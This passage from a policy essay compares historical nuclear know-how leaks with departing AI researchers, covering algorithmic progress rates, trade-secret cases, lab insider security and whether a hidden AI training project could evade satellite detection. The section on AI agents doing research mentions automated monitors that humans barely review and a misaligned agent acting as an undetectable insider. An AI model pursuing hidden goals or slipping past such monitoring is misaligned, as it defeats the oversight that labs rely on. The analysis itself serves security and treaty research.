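### Sharing machines without sharing designs

Urenco's owners eventually found a way to put centrifuges in other countries without sharing the designs. In 2003 Urenco moved centrifuge design and manufacture into a separate Enrichment Technology Company (ETC). A treaty that Britain, Germany and the Netherlands signed with France at Cardiff in 2005 allowed the French nuclear company Areva to buy half of ETC and use its centrifuges in a new plant at Tricastin. An earlier treaty with the United States covered a Urenco plant in New Mexico, which started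 up in 2010.

ETC supplies these machines as "black boxes". Operators feed in uranium, watch the instruments and collect the product, while ETC's own staff make and install the centrifuges and keep the designs and manufacturing methods to themselves. When Areva became an owner of ETC, its enrichment engineers did not gain the right to see inside the machines. An operator who wanted to take know-how to a national program could therefore bring a lot about running a cascade but much less about building one. Khan, by contrast, had helped to translate the designs at FDO.

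This looks like a real improvement, but France and the United States are an easy test because both already had nuclear weapons and their own centrifuge research, so neither had much reason to break open a machine and copy it. A government that badly wanted the design could do so, but it would lose its supplier and its reputation. The buyer also depends on a foreign company for repairs. And the people at ETC who design the machines still know how they work, so the owners still have to watch them, though there are fewer people to watch.

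### The Soviet delay

After the war, the Soviet Union moved German scientists to its own territory. It had to let them go home eventually, and it wanted their knowledge to be out of date by then.

The Soviet Union began by limiting what the German scientists in its atomic program learned. According to the CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program*, Soviet managers set up pairs of research groups on the same problem, one with Germans and one without. The Soviet group received the Germans' results, but the Germans seldom saw the Soviet group's. In the autumn of 1952, officials gathered most of the Germans at Sukhumi, took everyone there off classified work and let them publish papers for the first time. The first group left for Germany about two and a half years later, in March 1955.

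Zippe's case was slightly different. Oleynikov (2000) writes that officials sent Zippe to a factory in Leningrad in late 1952, where he worked on centrifuges for another two years. He then spent two years in a transition camp in Kiev and went home in 1956. So the usual wait was between two and two and a half years. The CIA believed, though, that some Germans elsewhere in the Soviet Union kept doing secret work after the others had stopped.

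The delay failed in Zippe's case because Western engineers had made so little progress that his two-year-old knowledge was still well ahead of theirs. A delay works best in a fast-moving field, where methods soon lose their value, and Soviet officials could not easily know how fast the West was moving. Britain and the United States had also been running Operation Dragon since the late 1940s, tracking Germans in the Soviet project so that officers could question them when they returned. If a scientist went to East Germany, British and American intelligence secretly encouraged him to defect, according to the National Security Archive.

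Soviet officials may have cared less about protecting Zippe's centrifuge design than about hiding how they used it. They started a prototype centrifuge plant in 1957 and kept their progress secret for some thirty years. When Zippe patented his design in the West, a Soviet engineer who had developed the machine further was furious. His government lost control of the design but did not protest. The engineer explained in a 1991 book that a protest would have revealed how advanced the Soviet Union was.

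Governments did themselves more harm by holding people who wanted to leave. In *Serving Two Dictators*, Mick (2010) studied about 3,000 German specialists whom the Soviet Union put to work on rockets, aircraft, atomic research and other projects. Many worked hard at first because they thought it would get them home. When they finished a project and their managers gave them another, they realized that being useful only prolonged their stay. Many then did what their managers required but stopped offering new ideas. The security police kept the most outspoken critics up to two years longer than the rest. At one atomic laboratory two scientists went on strike, and one of them was sentenced to 25 years in a labour camp.

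A paid one-year wait, agreed to in advance, would cause less resentment. But the wait has to follow a scientist's last secret work, and managers are tempted to keep good scientists on such work for as long as they can. Zippe, for example, was still improving centrifuges while his colleagues in Sukhumi were writing papers.

### Qian Xuesen

The United States delayed Qian Xuesen for longer, with worse results. Qian came from China in 1935 to study aeronautics and became one of the leading rocket scientists at the California Institute of Technology. He helped found what became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had a security clearance during the war, and went to Germany in 1945 to question Hitler's rocket engineers. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship.

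In June 1950 the FBI accused Qian Xuesen of having belonged to a Communist group in Pasadena in the 1930s. He denied it, but lost his security clearance and with it much of his work. When he decided to go back to China, customs officers seized his luggage, which contained many papers. Immigration officials detained him for two weeks and later ordered his deportation, but other officials refused to let him leave because he knew too much. He spent the next five years teaching in California under close watch, until his knowledge of American weapons was thought to be out of date.

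Qian finally sailed in September 1955, soon after China released eleven American airmen. Dan Kimball, who had been under secretary of the Navy when Qian lost his clearance, called the US treatment of Qian "the stupidest thing this country ever did". In 1956 the Chinese government put Qian in charge of its new missile research academy. In October 1966 China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory.

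Kimball was probably right about the decision, but its benefit to China is easy to exaggerate. Nobody has shown that Qian ever spied. He had family in China and might eventually have gone back without any pressure. The Soviet Union also supplied China with missiles, drawings and advisers in the late 1950s, and the first missile China built was a copy of a Soviet one. Qian contributed mainly by knowing how to set up a rocket program, train its staff and advise the government on what to attempt first. Five years away from secret work could have made his figures out of date, but it did little to make that knowledge less useful.

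Qian's case also shows how a security check can lead a scientist to take know-how to another country. While he had a clearance, a good post and an application for citizenship, he used his knowledge for the United States. The FBI doubted his loyalty on weak evidence and took away his reasons to stay.

### Paying people to stay

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had good reasons to leave. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, and laboratories paid wages late or not at all. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began work in 1994, and a similar centre opened in Kiev. According to the Congressional Research Service (2005), the centres gave weapons scientists research grants so that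 they would not sell their knowledge. The grants paid for civilian projects that the scientists could do in their own countries.

Deborah Ball, an analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber tested whether Western grants made Russian scientists less willing to work in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. They surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes, and about a fifth said they would consider working in those countries (Ball and Gerber 2005, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*). Half of the sample had received Western grants. In a 2004 talk on the survey, Ball said that 12 per cent of the grant recipients would consider such a move, compared with 25 per cent of those who had never had a Western grant (Ball and Gerber, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*).

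Scientists with Western grants may have been different to begin with. Someone who speaks English and has friends in American laboratories is more likely to win a grant and less likely to want to live in North Korea. Ball and Gerber could partly check this, because some of the scientists had Russian grants. In a conference paper, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, they report that Russian grants did not make scientists less willing to go. So the difference does not come simply from having a grant or being good at winning one, but it could still come from ties to the West that a scientist had before applying.

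The survey has other weaknesses. Russia's atomic ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes, so they missed many of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons. Funding for the survey came through the same science centre program it was evaluating. The percentages also do not quite fit together, since two halves at 12 and 25 per cent would average about 18 or 19, while Ball gave the overall figure as 21. Scientists' willingness to "consider" a job in Iran also does not show that any of them took one. Among those who answered, scientists who had done weapons research were as willing to go as the rest. Most respondents favoured controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad.

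Few scientists seem to have gone abroad. In *Swords into Market Shares* (2000), Schweitzer wrote that few Russian weapons experts had sold their secrets by then, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to look for other work, many as traders and handymen. He had been the first director of the Moscow centre, so he had an interest in its success. Nobody can say how many would have gone without the grants. The best-known suspect is Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked for three decades at a Soviet nuclear weapons institute. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) notes that he denied helping Iran's nuclear program and said his work at the institute had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

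Grants are better at stopping scientists from selling know-how out of poverty than from sharing it out of conviction or greed. A report from the National Academies warned that the centre could not prevent determined espionage on its own, and that one or two people like Fuchs could do serious damage without emigrating. Scientists could also pass on knowledge by teaching at home, without giving up their grants, flats or jobs or applying for a visa. Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that the problem was increasingly foreigners coming to former Soviet institutes to train. In 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg.

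## What a departing AI researcher can take

The scientists who left nuclear programs took papers, drawings and whatever they remembered. A researcher who leaves an AI company could take all of these, plus a finished model. How much a new employer would gain depends on what the researcher brings, how soon others would have found it anyway, and whether the employer has the computers to use it.

### Five kinds of know-how

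The table separates five kinds of AI know-how. Its entries are rough judgements, since nobody has measured how fast each kind goes out of date.

| Kind | Fits in memory? | How fast it ages | Worth without large computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | Rivals catch up within months, but the model keeps working | High, because the holder only has to run the model |
| Code | Only its general design | Months to a year or two | Low for training code |
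| Algorithmic insights | Yes, often in a few sentences | Until others find or publish them, often within months | Low to moderate |
| Data and training recipes | The data no, the recipes partly | Perhaps a year or two | Moderate for anyone training small models |
| Research judgement | Yes, but mostly as tacit knowledge | Years | Low, because it needs experiments to work on |

A large model's weights are too big to memorize but fit on a portable drive. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 671 billion parameters and takes up roughly 700 gigabytes, and one powerful server can run it. A thief could retrain a stolen model to remove its safeguards, or use its answers to train another model, which is called distillation. He would not learn from the weights alone how to build the next model.

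Code is less useful outside the company that wrote it. A company writes its training software for its own chips and network, so another company would have to rewrite much of it. Good free software for training models also exists, so a new company does not have to write everything itself.

Insights are the easiest thing for a departing researcher to take. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by trial and error to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept the details secret, but a researcher who knew them could have explained the main idea in one conversation. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method with its R1 model, and OpenAI's research chief said DeepSeek had independently found some of the same core ideas. A departing researcher could therefore have saved a rival a few months at most by sharing the method. He could also have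 told the rival which approaches had failed, which companies seldom publish.

An insight may be of little use to a group with little compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review in which University of Chicago researchers found that the largest past algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A small group could hardly have discovered them alone, so being told about them would spare it experiments it lacked the compute to run. But it might not be able to use them at the scale where they were shown to work.

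Some of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data quality could account for most of the gains. If so, a departing researcher who remembers only the algorithms would lack much of what made the old employer's models good. A researcher could also remember how the team filtered its text, or the order in which it trained the model on different material, but would still have to collect the data again.

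Research judgement means knowing which of many plausible ideas deserves an expensive experiment, and when to give up on a training run that is going badly. It resembles the judgement of experienced weapons designers. Researchers take it with them when they leave, whether or not the company wants them to.

### Measuring an insight in compute

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, or g^(m/12) over m months. If a researcher brings insights that the new employer would otherwise have acquired m months later, the employer can immediately train an equally capable model with g^(m/12) times less compute.

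| Lead | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| 12 months | 3 | 6 | 60 |

A six-month lead cuts the cost of a $100 million training run to about $58 million if g is 3, $41 million if g is 6 and $13 million if g is 60.

The advantage shrinks as others make progress. After t months the remaining factor is g^((m−t)/12), so at g = 6 a six-month lead gives a factor of 2.4 on arrival, 1.6 after three months, and 1, meaning no advantage, after six. The formula also assumes that the researcher knows everything the old employer learned during the lead. A researcher who knows only half of it brings a factor of about 1.6 instead of 2.4, if the improvements multiply together. Large AI companies divide their work among many teams, so half would be a lot for one person to know.

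The three values of g come from studies that measured different things. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of about 3 each year. They used data from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the same figure and points out that a company can use a better training method as soon as its next run.

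The figure of 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. A newer model may score higher because it used more compute or because its makers had better methods. To separate the two, the paper uses families of models that Meta trained in the same way at different sizes, which show how much compute alone improves the score. Only three families had enough data. Two implied fourfold or fivefold gains a year and the third implied twentyfold, so the overall range ran from 1 to 50.

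MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figure. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a California research group worried about advanced AI. The paper measures how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach a given test score fell from 2023 to 2025. The weighted average was a factor of about 60 a year, and the median was 16. The author forecast a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

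The results ranged from about 2 times a year to nearly 30,000, depending on the score chosen. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic said two models had skewed the results because they used unusually large amounts of compute for their capabilities. Removing those models still gave an average of 44 and a median of 16, and the critic withdrew the objection. He still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, but he agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up progress.

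A follower catches up faster than a leader advances because it knows that the goal is possible, can read what others have published, and can train a small model on the answers of a larger one. MIRI counts all of these advantages. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models in 2025, and their 2024 study ended before most of the recent progress in the later stages of training. For estimating what a departing researcher adds, 60 is probably much too high, because the new employer would get most of those advantages without him. But 3 is probably somewhat low, since it omits the later stages of training, where companies now keep many of their secrets. I'd use 6 a year, which makes a six-month lead worth a factor of about 2.4. That greatly reduces the compute needed by a company that already has the computers, but a group with a hundredth of the compute it needs would still be short by a factor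 of about 40.

### How long a secret lasts

Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models overall. That lag roughly limits how long a secret is useful, because an open-weight company that can match a model after four months has either found the leader's secrets or managed without them. At g = 6, a four-month lead amounts to a factor of 1.8.

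A secret could last longer than the time between a model's release and an open-weight model matching its test scores. Companies often use a new model internally before they release it, so the insight behind it may already be many months old at release. An open-weight company may also have matched the scores without learning the secret, by using more compute, tuning to the tests or distillation (training on another model's outputs). In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If that is how they caught up, they may have copied what Claude could do without learning how Anthropic had built it.

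Publishing a model's weights also does not necessarily reveal how it was trained. Someone who downloads the model can use it immediately but may not be able to make a better one. A departing researcher who knows how to train such a model could therefore be valuable to a group that doesn't, even if the model he worked on is no longer ahead of the free ones. And four months is an average. A company might keep one unusually good idea secret for years without anyone outside knowing.

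### What has reached the courts

Linwei Ding's case is the best documented. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022, though nobody accused him of taking model weights. According to Fox Business' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies*, he transferred more than 1,000 files totaling roughly 14,000 pages, and 105 documents were central to the case. Those documents described Google's AI chips, the network hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

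This material is closer to the plans of an enrichment plant than to a bomb design, because it is useful mainly to someone who can build or buy thousands of chips. Ding seems to have understood this. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan, the company he founded in China in 2023, claimed in a document that it had experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He was trying to raise the money to do so.

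Google discovered Ding's theft late and by luck. Ding resigned on 26 December 2023. Three days later Google learned that he had appeared as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). Google's security staff had received a tip, according to The Wire China. They then checked his laptop's logs and found the uploads, most of which were more than a year old. Apparently nobody had looked at the logs closely enough to notice them earlier. Camera footage showed that someone else had scanned Ding's badge at the office while he was in China.

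In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In that ruling Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports. At the sentencing twelve days later, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort". Perhaps he meant that Ding copied files methodically but had no clear plan to use them to help China.

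Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the usual range was zero to six months, which he thought too lenient. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts.

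On 19 October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. One was MiraclePlus, a start-up investor that the department said had given Zhisuan its first funding. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets. Zhisuan developed software for training AI models, but the reported evidence does not show that it trained a competitive model.

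Xuechen Li helped develop Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, before resigning to join OpenAI, another American company. In August 2025 xAI sued him, alleging that he had copied confidential files to his own storage shortly before he resigned and had sold about $7 million of xAI stock around the same time. xAI said it found the copying in a review of its security logs about two weeks after he left, and that he had admitted in writing to taking files. In September a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

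xAI then sued OpenAI itself, claiming that it had hired xAI staff to get their secrets. In February 2026 the same judge dismissed that complaint, but allowed xAI to revise it, because the company had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI was responsible for what the employees took. An employer can evidently gain from hiring a rival's staff without breaking the law, and it is very hard to prove from outside which of their ideas came from the old job.

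A thief can avoid leaving logs by photographing a screen, as is alleged in a newer case. In February 2026 American prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers with stealing secrets about phone processors from Google and other companies and sending some of them to Iran. According to the indictment, Google noticed one engineer's file transfers in 2023 and cut off her access, and she later photographed the screen of the computer her husband used for work at another company, the night before the couple flew to Iran. These are still allegations, and the secrets were not about training AI, but anyone with a phone could copy a page of training settings in the same way.

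All of these cases involve files or photographs, because those leave evidence. A researcher who remembers an insight and uses it at a new job will seldom end up in court. American law can protect a specific secret even if a departing employee only memorized it, but it lets employees use their general skill and experience, and the two are hard to tell apart. We can therefore learn very little from the court cases about how much know-how researchers take with them in memory.

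### Companies that leavers founded

Lawful departures are better evidence of what researchers can do with memory and judgement. Several companies founded by former employees of leading laboratories had competitive models within two years. The table includes DeepSeek for comparison.

| Company | Where the founders came from | Time to a competitive model | Money and computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | About two years: founded early 2021, Claude released March 2023 | About $1 billion raised by then, including a reported investment by Google |
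| Mistral | Google DeepMind and Meta | About eight months: founded April 2023, Mixtral released December 2023 | €105 million at first and about €385 million more in December; rented computers |
| xAI | DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and others, with Musk | About eight months to match the older GPT-3.5, in November 2023; nearly two years to reach the front, in February 2025 | About $12 billion raised by 2025; a data centre with 100,000 chips at first, later about twice as many |
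| DeepSeek | A Chinese hedge fund | About a year and a half: founded 2023, DeepSeek-V3 released December 2024 | The fund's own money; 2,048 chips for the final training run |

The times are not strictly comparable, because "competitive" meant something different in each case. Mixtral and the first Grok roughly matched GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. Anthropic released Claude on the same day that OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4. But Anthropic had finished an early version in the summer of 2022 and chosen not to release it, so its founders needed about a year and a half to build a model.

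Mistral did the most with the least money. Its three founders had all worked on large language models, and two of them had helped build Meta's LLaMA. They knew how to train a small model well, and within five months they released one that beat a Meta model nearly twice its size. People without this experience would very likely have taken longer, although Meta had published its models' design and weights, so much of what the founders knew was public.

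xAI suggests that experience was not enough to reach the front. Its staff came from the best laboratories and had a respectable model within months, but they caught up with the leaders only after Musk had built one of the largest computers in the world. The critic of MIRI's estimate used Grok 3, the model that caught up, as an example of a company making up for inefficient methods with a huge amount of compute. If he was right, money did more for xAI than any secret its staff brought with them.

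The table also leaves out companies that did less well, so someone who looked only at Anthropic, Mistral and xAI would overestimate how reliably experienced people succeed. Inflection, which a DeepMind co-founder helped start in 2022, raised about $1.5 billion and built a large cluster, but Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars but had not released a model by the end of 2025, possibly by choice.

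DeepSeek built its models mainly with people who had not worked at US laboratories. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 of its researchers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent some time at an American institution, possibly a university. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3 would have cost about $5.6 million at normal chip rental prices. That figure leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips.

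A company can build a strong model without hiring anyone from the leading laboratories, but DeepSeek may still have used their know-how. It learned from published papers and open-weight models, and OpenAI accused it of distilling ChatGPT. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek had also built up its own staff and about 10,000 advanced chips before founding the company. Hiring researchers from American laboratories would probably have saved DeepSeek some months, much as Khan's suppliers saved Pakistan from having to learn to make every part.

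### What companies do about insiders

AI companies protect model weights better than ideas. In May 2025 Anthropic applied a stricter security standard, ASL-3, to its new model Claude Opus 4. According to its announcement, the standard includes more than 100 security controls. Two people have to authorize access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. The weights are so large that copying them out under this limit would take a long time, which gives security staff a chance to notice. The limit doesn't protect an insight that can be written down in a few sentences.

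About a week before Anthropic applied the ASL-3 standard, it changed its policy so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, including employees with regular access to the systems that process the weights. Those employees could do the most damage, but they are also much harder to stop than outsiders because they need the weights for their daily work. The change was at least candid, since a company that claimed to have stopped them would deserve some doubt.

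OpenAI and Google DeepMind also concentrate on weights. In June 2025 OpenAI listed access controls, limits on outgoing traffic, monitoring and an insider-risk program among its safeguards. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, calls for stronger protection of the weights as models become more dangerous. OpenAI has also tried to protect ideas. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that it had divided sensitive projects into "tents" and that staff could discuss a project only with colleagues in the same tent. This is Groves's method, and it probably has the same drawbacks.

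Some employers try to delay leavers. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had barred some staff in Britain from working for a competitor for up to a year after leaving, on full pay. A year is three times as long as open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, so most of an ordinary leaver's insights should be out of date by the end of it, though his judgement would not be. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google are based, does not enforce such agreements against ordinary employees, so a researcher there can join a competitor immediately.

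Outside experts also tend to think of the weights first. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society. Its ten most important priorities include special hardware for storing weights and ways to protect weights, code and data while they are in use. It also recommends vetting people for access to sensitive AI work, but not as a top-ten priority. Several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, so the ranking may slightly favour technical measures, although RAND, the research organization that co-produced the work, had independent reviewers look for such bias.

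Vetting would have done little to stop Ding. By all accounts, his record was clean when Google hired him in 2019, and he started copying files three years later, when a Chinese company was trying to recruit him. Khan also passed vetting before he had any known plan to steal. In cases like these, reviewing logs while the employee still works there is more useful than vetting.

### When AI systems do the research

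AI systems now do much of the work that used to give researchers their know-how. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the code the company was adding to its software. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 working days of AI effort for every day of human work.

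A researcher who has not written the code will remember less of it. If an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, tries fifty versions of a training method overnight and reports the best one, the researcher may know which version worked best but not why the others failed. He would leave knowing less than someone who had spent weeks on the same experiments. The details would stay behind in the models, the internal tools and the records of what the agents had done.

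A departing researcher's new employer could give him AI agents, which might quickly reconstruct the details he is missing. How well this works depends on how far the old employer's internal models are ahead of those anyone can buy. If the gap is small, a researcher who remembers the main idea can have an agent write the code again. If it is large, he would lose the model that had helped him most, and could keep using it only with stolen weights.

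Model weights could contain part of the old employer's research ability as well as its product, which makes them more valuable to steal. An AI agent's transcripts are attractive for a similar reason. Human researchers seldom write down why they dropped an idea, but a transcript may contain every step, so some knowledge that used to be tacit can be copied. The transcripts of a good research project might be worth more to a rival than the person who supervised it.

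Copying could also become harder to detect. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August 2026. Its automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. These monitors look mainly for misbehaving AI, and an employee's request for an agent to collect files could go unnoticed among many legitimate ones. Pistillo and colleagues also regard a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as a new kind of insider. It could have wide access to the company's systems, and no interview or background check would reveal its plans.

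Human judgement still matters for now. Pistillo and colleagues describe a recent Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and the only meaningful human contribution was setting the direction. They also find that people still make the major decisions at these companies. A researcher who leaves today may therefore take fewer details than one who left in 2021 but a better sense of which directions are worth pursuing. That kind of know-how lasts longest, and security logs don't record it.

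If AI systems doubled the pace at which methods improve, so that g rose from 6 to 36, a six-month lead would be worth a factor of 6 instead of 2.4. But rivals with similar systems would also rediscover things sooner, so the six months might shrink to three, bringing the factor back to about 2.4. A leaver's knowledge would then be worth about as much as before, unless his old employer had pulled so far ahead that nobody else was making the same discoveries.

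## Whether departing researchers could start a hidden AI project

Most people who leave an AI company have no reason to hide what they do next. They can join a competitor or start one openly, as the founders of Anthropic and Mistral did. No treaty limits advanced AI, so no inspectors are looking for secret projects. Some researchers would have a reason to hide their work if governments agreed to halt AI development or to do all of it in one joint project. Some would then be out of work, and others would know things that nobody outside the project could legally use.

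A government might also hide a project now to keep its rivals from learning how far along it is. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for MIRI that would halt work on AI much more capable than people. They think large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may start building them as they recognize what such AI could do for them.

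### What it would need besides people

Chips would be the hardest thing to get. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a hidden project could not make its own, because a factory for the most advanced AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today. The project would have to get them from the existing stock. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose because those chips probably belong to many different owners.

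The project would also need electricity, a building with heavy cooling, and money that did not come from public investors. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s, a common type of Nvidia AI chip, at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each.

A hidden project could have a fairly small staff. OpenAI listed 470 contributors to GPT-5, while the papers on two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, list 199 and 168 authors. In 2025 David Luan, who ran an AI research lab at Amazon, said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a leading model with a huge amount of compute. A few experienced people could teach the others, as William Penney did for the British bomb, so the project would not have to recruit all its experts from elsewhere. Ordinary engineers could run the data centre.

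A group of former employees could not do all of this alone, because they would have to spend a billion dollars or more and connect a large data centre to the grid without their own government noticing. They would need a government willing to shelter them, much as Khan needed Bhutto. According to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the computing power for AI. Both already have plenty of good researchers, and a defector might save either country some months. A rich country that had bought chips but had few experts would have more to gain, because without defectors it might not be able to train a leading model at all.

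### One training run in numbers

By September 2025 the largest published estimate for training a single model was 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A chip like the H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run project might use 40 per cent of that on average. One chip would do about 6.2 × 10²¹ operations in 180 days, so finishing the run in that time would take about 80,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and the equipment around it, they would draw about 110 megawatts (MW).

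Suppose former employees of a leading company bring the project insights it would otherwise have gained six months later. The table shows what this would save if better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3, 6 or 60 a year, the three rates used earlier. The prices use the 2025 figure for an H100.

| Insight brought by the leavers | Chips for 180 days | Power | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
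| None | 80,000 | 110 MW | $2.5 billion |
| Six months, at 3 times a year | 46,000 | 65 MW | $1.5 billion |
| Six months, at 6 times a year | 33,000 | 46 MW | $1 billion |
| Six months, at 60 times a year | 10,000 | 15 MW | $0.3 billion |

Union Carbide estimated that a small secret centrifuge plant would need about 4 MW. The full training run needs almost 30 times as much power, and even the smallest version in the table needs nearly four times as much. A secret attempt to match the best AI models would therefore draw much more power than one to enrich uranium for a bomb, though only for six months.

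These numbers are probably too low for a project meant to match today's leaders, because companies have very likely trained larger models since September 2025. A run twice the size would take twice as many chips. The calculation also leaves out failed runs and the experiments that come before a big one. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a trend of chips doing about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. With chips a year newer, the same run would need about 70 MW instead of 110.

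A government with stolen weights could skip the training run and use the model on equipment that fits in a small room. It would need far more equipment to run thousands of copies at once, as AI companies do when they use their models to do research. The model would also fall behind unless the government trained it further. Scher and colleagues would ban further training of an existing model using more than 10²³ operations, a five-thousandth of the run in the example. They evidently think someone who already has a good model could make it dangerous with much less compute than it took to build.

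### How easily other governments could find it

Koopmanschap and Barten looked at how small a data centre must be for other governments to struggle to find it. They think one that its owner has not tried to hide is mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s, or 10 MW. Smaller ones are much harder to find. They cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

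The limit of 10,000 comes from one study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program that picks out data centres from satellite images. It found every site in his sample that used more than 10 MW and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a single study can prove that sites of a certain size are detectable, but not that smaller ones are undetectable. Intelligence agencies may also have methods that outside researchers don't know about.

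Scher and colleagues arrive at similar sizes with a little more confidence. They say sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and intelligence services could probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They think governments could locate the large sites within days or weeks. MIRI wants a treaty, so it has some reason to be hopeful about enforcing one. But its staff admit that a government could obstruct the search on its own territory, and they don't rely on satellites alone to catch it.

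Every version of the training run in the table is roughly in the range where a hidden site is possible but risky. The leavers' six-month lead saves the project a billion dollars or more but does not make the site small enough to be safe from discovery. The run shrinks to the size at which detection starts to fail only at the highest rate of progress, which is probably much too high an estimate of what a leaver adds.

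Neither paper gives a probability of detection, which would be hard to calculate because nobody can count the hidden projects that went unnoticed. Intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's calutrons, which suggests some caution about claims that a large plant is bound to attract attention.

A treaty might also ban much smaller training runs than the one in the example. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any above 10²⁴ operations. On the same assumptions as before, about 160 chips could do that much in 180 days, and satellites would probably not find them. The resulting model would not match today's best, since even DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute. But as methods improve, the same amount of compute produces a better model each year, so training under the limit could later produce a dangerous model. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites is the part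 of a treaty most likely to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

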